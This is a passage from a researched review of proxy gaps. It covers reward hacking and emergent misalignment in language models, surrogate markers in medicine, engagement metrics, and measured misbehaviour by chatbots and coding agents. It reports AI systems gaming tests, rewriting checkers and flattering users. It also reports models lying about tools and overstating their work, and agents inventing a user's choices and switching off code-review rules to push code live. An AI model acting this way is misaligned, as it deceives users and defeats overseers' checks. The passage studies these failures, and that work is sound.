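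To check the method on models with known tendencies, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the result is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

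They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the increase suggests that they learned something broader than a few memorised tricks.

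The main experiment compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 only for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer agentic ones.

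Code style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could not finish the work without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
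|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. It then behaved well, apparently because it expected credit for doing so. A developer who tested only that version would have seen a fairly honest model. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

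This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. It is also weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the method had failed. Some documents may also have been more persuasive than others, which could bias any single gap but would not easily explain a rise between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

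### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

A policy that learns to exploit one proxy might also misbehave where no proxy is involved. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misconduct, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the gap carrying over to new contexts in models that had learned to exploit the company's own coding tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds that later safety training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour on tests that resembled ordinary chats. Up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests, so the chat tests alone would have wrongly suggested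 that the problem was solved.

Inoculation prompting, a change to the training instructions, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but because cheating no longer violates its instructions, it is less likely to associate cheating with being a bad actor. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

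Attempts to reproduce the spread elsewhere have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but they did not consistently become misaligned more widely. The highest overall rate of misalignment, averaged over six tests, was 14.8 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter model called Olmo. About 12 of those points came from one test, in which the model could frame a human colleague to win a larger role for itself and did so 71 percent of the time. On a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, it misbehaved 3 percent of the time.

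Inoculation did not clearly help in these experiments. Instructing the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment, although Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny got clearer results when they trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompts, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that had not cheated.

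They then tried to protect the model before the coding training by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it.

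Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. Documents that created a new association, between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, did carry over as intended. This explanation is still tentative because the experiments used only one model and one training environment.

### Where the remedy leaves gaps

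A model can pass ordinary tests after inoculation and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. When they then asked it unrelated questions using the same prompt, 21.6 percent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, a setup closer to reinforcement learning.

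The triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This usually suppressed an unwanted persona that the model would otherwise have learned from the training data. But a prompt telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

Diluting bad training data with good data has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An average over general questions would miss this, and a tester who didn't know about the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

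These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, rather than reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues think Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misalignment because the model learns from its own outputs and reasons before answering. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on examples that included reasoning lowered the rate of misalignment from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. The researchers also consider cheating on tests less inherently harmful than most of the behaviour in their own data. Their results are a good reason to look for hidden triggers in inoculated models, but they don't show how common such triggers are in Claude.

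### How cheating starts and transfers in small models

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to find where cheating originates. The model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it, but the model can edit both. The proxy is whether the check passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which the researchers can compute exactly.

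With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight open models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then added a common preliminary step, in which the models imitated a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept only those that passed the check, which left about 15,600. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, had passed by cheating.

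That was enough to change what the larger models learned next. They hardly cheated after imitation alone. During reinforcement learning, however, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, peaked at cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero, and smaller models stayed below 20 percent. For small models, the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. With 100 of them in a set of 2,000, Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time.

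The cheating also transferred to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The table shows how often an AI monitor judged a program that passed the visible tests to be cheating.

| Model | Before training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not stated | 17% |

When Qwen2.5-7B cheated in Countdown-Code, it almost always rewrote the checker, while on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests. Training on an arithmetic game might instead have made the models worse at honest programming, which would raise the share of passing programs that cheat. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 4 to 41 percent, because honest passes would have had to fall by about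 94 percent.

Removing the cheating examples before imitation training kept cheating near zero and gave the best arithmetic performance of any remedy tested. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also reduced it, and the reduction carried over to HumanEval, where the largest penalty lowered Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate from 38 to 15 percent. A strict instruction not to touch the tests suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving the problems.

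### When the gap carries over

The gap carries over most clearly between tasks that offer similar ways to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character or set of values, then trained them on coding tasks they could exploit. The character training did not prevent them from cheating on new tasks, including versions of the impossible coding tasks described in the previous section.

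Transfer also occurs outside code. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations and tested it on synthetic and fictional ones. The model's best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those kinds of regulation. This shows that skill at finding loopholes can transfer, but not that a model would look for them unprompted.

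It is much less predictable whether learning to cheat will lead a model to unrelated misconduct. This spread was strong in Anthropic's models and inconsistent in the open models at the AI Security Institute, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and training methods. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches the problem more systematically, comparing over 100 sequences of training stages and testing each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, comparatively little is known about how such sequences shape an agent's later behaviour. This gap in the evidence is important because commercial language models typically go through several training stages.

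Evidence from the largest models is less direct, because it shows that they are aware of graders but not that they would favor a grader over users. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward. Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether such models would favor the grader, but they have not yet shown that it works on long tasks or on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

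## Metrics of deployed systems set against outcomes measured separately

Companies choose proxies for deployed systems because they are quick and cheap to record. Researchers can sometimes compare these proxies with a separately measured outcome, such as how ill patients are or what users say they want. Doctors have the longest experience with such comparisons because they often judge a treatment by a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see who lives longer.

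### How medicine tests a stand-in measure

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only those whose extra beats had mostly disappeared. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5 percent).

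The measurement was accurate. Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs apparently also triggered fatal heart rhythms. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where a treatment improves a marker associated with better health but still harms patients.

The American statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion in 1989 that rules out such markers. Once we know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

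P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker).

Suppose half of patients have many extra heartbeats and a 10 percent risk of death, and the other half have few and a 4 percent risk. Overall, 7 percent die. A drug moves four-fifths of the first group into the second, so 90 percent of patients now have few extra beats. From the marker alone, we would expect deaths to fall to 4.6 percent. But if the drug also kills 5 percent of patients by another route, deaths rise to about 9.6 percent. The criterion exposes the problem, because among patients with few extra beats, about 9 percent of the treated die, compared with 4 percent of the untreated.

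This can also happen without a side effect. Another condition might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats treats only a symptom. Or a drug may improve the marker in people who gain nothing from the change and worsen it in the few whose health depends on it.

The criterion applies to AI if we think of optimisation as the treatment. If heavily optimised answers that score 2 on a reward model are worse on average than ordinary answers that also score 2, the reward score fails the criterion, however well it ranks ordinary answers. The simulated proxies whose correlation with the true reward broke down under optimisation failed in this way. A proxy should therefore be judged by how much the outcome changes when somebody raises the proxy, which an ordinary correlation does not measure.

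Prentice's criterion is hard to use in practice. A trial can show that a marker fails it, but a small difference could go unnoticed, so a trial cannot quite prove that a marker meets it. A marker that works for one drug may also fail for the next. Buyse and colleagues (2000) therefore proposed using many trials and plotting each treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome. If the points lie close to a line, a new treatment's effect on the marker is a reasonable guide to its effect on the outcome.

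### Choosing a metric from past experiments

Online platforms are well placed to use this method because they run thousands of randomised experiments on their own products. In these experiments, called A/B tests, a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. The outcome it cares about, such as whether people still use the service a year later, is known too late to guide most decisions, so engineers rely on quicker metrics.

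Short-term metrics can improve when a product gets worse. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Microsoft's search engine Bing return very poor results to some users. Searches per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues recommended instead counting how often people returned to the site, which should rise only if they find what they want.

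A company can use an archive of past A/B tests to check a metric before relying on it. But simply correlating each test's estimated effects on the metric and on the slow outcome can mislead, because both estimates come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher on both, even if the change being tested did nothing.

This bias can reverse the sign of the estimated correlation. Suppose the true effects on the metric and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, so changes that raise the metric tend to lower the outcome. Chance differences between the groups add noise with a variance of 4 each and a correlation of 0.6. The estimated effects then have a covariance of −0.5 + 2.4 = 1.9 and a variance of 5 each, which gives a correlation of +0.38. The metric looks useful, although using it would usually lead the company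 to choose the worse version. Bibaut and colleagues (2024), working with Netflix, analyse this problem in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, and their remedies include estimating the noise from differences between individual users and subtracting it.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2023) combines several quick metrics into one and finds that the best combination depends on the size of the new experiment. With few users, a steady metric that follows the outcome only loosely can be more useful than a noisy one that follows it closely. The noise averages out as the number of users grows, so the metric that follows the outcome closely should then get more weight. The method did better than several simpler ones on an archive of experiments from a large recommendation system.

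Checking a proxy against an archive of past product changes is a much better test than measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, because the archive shows what happened when the product changed. But it contains only changes that engineers thought worth trying, and most of those are small. Training a model against the chosen metric optimizes it far more strongly and could lead to cases unlike any in the archive. The long-term outcome used to check the metric is usually also something the company values, such as continued use, and people may keep using a service they would rather give up.

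### Health-care cost in place of need

One of the best-documented proxy gaps in a deployed system comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically nominated patients with scores in the top 3 percent for its extra-help programme.

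The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they have less access to care. At the programme's cutoff score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

To measure the effect of this gap, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

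The second figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a real system would have to predict, so it measures the size of the gap rather than what new software would achieve. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent if it predicted active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score.

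The reference measure relies on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often receive fewer of them. This would make Black patients look healthier than they are and the gap look too small. Test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, showed the same pattern as the diagnoses.

The case also shows why better prediction may not help. A larger model with more data might have predicted cost more accurately, but it would still have passed over the same sick patients. The improvement came from changing what the model predicted.

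### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and likes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected about ten posts from each person's personalised feed, along with about ten of the most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the posts in a mixed order and answered questions about each one, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

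Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's selections made them feel worse about the out-group. They slightly preferred its posts overall, but not its political posts. The proxy gap was therefore concentrated in political content, and an average over all posts would have hidden it.

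The researchers also ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. Someone who values exposure to other views might count that as a new gap. The audit recorded reactions to individual posts on one occasion, so we cannot tell from it whether users were better off after months of either feed.

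Newer experiments change what people see and follow them for longer. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes one in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide rude and hostile posts from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These people spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. A platform that judged the change by engagement would have rejected it. A separate survey experiment suggested that hostile posts arouse curiosity, so people may click on them without being glad they did.

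Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed moved very frequent posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. Over two months, the team analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that a platform can narrow the gap between its proxy objective and human values without making its product less pleasant.

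It is less clear how much these feeds change people. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Feelings about the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation. The evidence that engagement ranking selects posts people don't want is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their attitudes. Both experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so they could not measure how ranking affects what people choose to post.

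### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

For chatbots, much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

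The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

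The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, and the test measured that approval again, with metrics that included thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. In the experiments on flattery, people rated sycophantic advice more highly, which suggests that such a test would favour the worse model. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence without this bias.

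OpenAI's account is weaker on causes. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. To measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without them, and it reports no such comparison. It also gives no figures for how often the model flattered people or what those people did as a result.

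A more trivial case has a better explanation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

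The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. Playful metaphors were a reasonable sign of the intended style, but the model learned to repeat one kind.

The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the model's own answers, including those that mentioned goblins, became examples for later training. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the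 Nerdy setting.

This explanation is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI could compare the reward's scores on similar answers and track the habit during training. This was easier because "goblin" is a single word that can be counted. Flattery has no such word, so the same kind of search would be much harder.

### How often chatbots misbehave

Neither account gives a rate of misbehaviour across all conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives some for OpenAI's models. The researchers took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, removed identifying details and had another model check the last reply in each for particular kinds of misbehaviour. They also tried to forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 by having it write the next reply in conversations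 people had had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting what work it completed | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

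The newer model did worse on some measures and better on others, so these records don't show a consistent trend across releases. Rates also varied for a single model over time, perhaps because OpenAI changed the model's instructions or people used it differently.

In calculator hacking, the clearest proxy failure in the table, the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for information. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, OpenAI traces this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, which Williams and colleagues think happened mainly because their simulated environment differed from the real one.

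When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all behaviours, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The sample also left out business customers, coding agents and people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

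### Coding agents in real use

There are many reports of misbehaviour by coding agents, but most cannot be used to calculate how often it happens. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* describes a project that has collected over 3,000 examples of reward hacking in ordinary use, with losses of up to thousands of dollars. The rate would be about 3 percent if these came from 100,000 sessions, but 0.003 percent if they came from 100 million. Nobody knows how many sessions there were, and people are more likely to report striking failures than dull ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly notes that giving agents long and difficult tasks probably makes such problems both more common and more visible.

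*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, avoided this problem by examining whole collections of sessions, whether or not anybody had complained. It covers about 8,600 sessions, some from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge looked for overselling, in which the agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence available to it supports, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

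The judge called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. A second model then argued for an innocent explanation of every severe case and could overturn the verdict. The table gives the percentage of sessions.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce staff |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7 | 5.7 |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8 | 0.1 |
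| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9 | 0.0 |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user for a series of design decisions, but the tool for asking was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. Another agent switched off the rules that required somebody to review its code, added the code to the main version of the project, and switched the rules back on. The code then went live automatically.

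These cases resemble the benchmarks in which agents pass visible tests without doing the work, except that here the proxy is often the agent's own report. Training may have rewarded agents for looking successful, but a transcript cannot establish that. Agents that evaded checks often reasoned that skipping them was "pragmatic" for a small change, which could reflect a badly designed reward or poor judgment about what the user would accept.

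The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions are in the sample. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total. Leaving those cases out would lower the rate from 1.9 to roughly 1.1 percent. Transluce suggests that this developer's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, which would give agents more checks to evade. A careful developer may therefore record more violations than a careless one. Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as among Transluce's staff, but the two groups probably differed in their tasks, models and habits. For the same reason, Transluce warns against using its data to compare models.

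Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead used developers' objections as the reference measure. They analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, so their results are not fully independent of Transluce's. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of these episodes and had misreported its own work in 23 percent.

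That is about 3,600 false reports, affecting at most 18 percent of sessions. Transluce found overselling in nearly 35 percent of its SWE-chat sessions. Its broader definition, which includes trivial exaggerations, probably explains part of the difference. But Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers noticed, so their figures omit the most successful deceptions.

Most of the visible harm was modest. About 90 percent of episodes did no harm beyond lost effort and trust, and just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. But where the logs showed a problem being fixed, the developer had usually had to demand it, so these figures do not show that the agents were safe on their own. Developers also discard much of what agents produce. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-chat that only 44 percent of agent-written code survives into the final version.

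Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the logs in 27 percent of all episodes, and in almost half of the episodes where the agent had misreported its work.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. The share of episodes involving broken instructions or false reports grew, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more reliably than it rewards honesty or obedience, because code is easier to test. The trend is clearest for broken instructions, whose share grew both among agents built into code editors and among those run from a command line. The increase in the share of false reports was not statistically significant within either group. Some of the overall increase may have occurred because more of the later sessions used command-line agents, whose users complained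 of false reports more often throughout the period.
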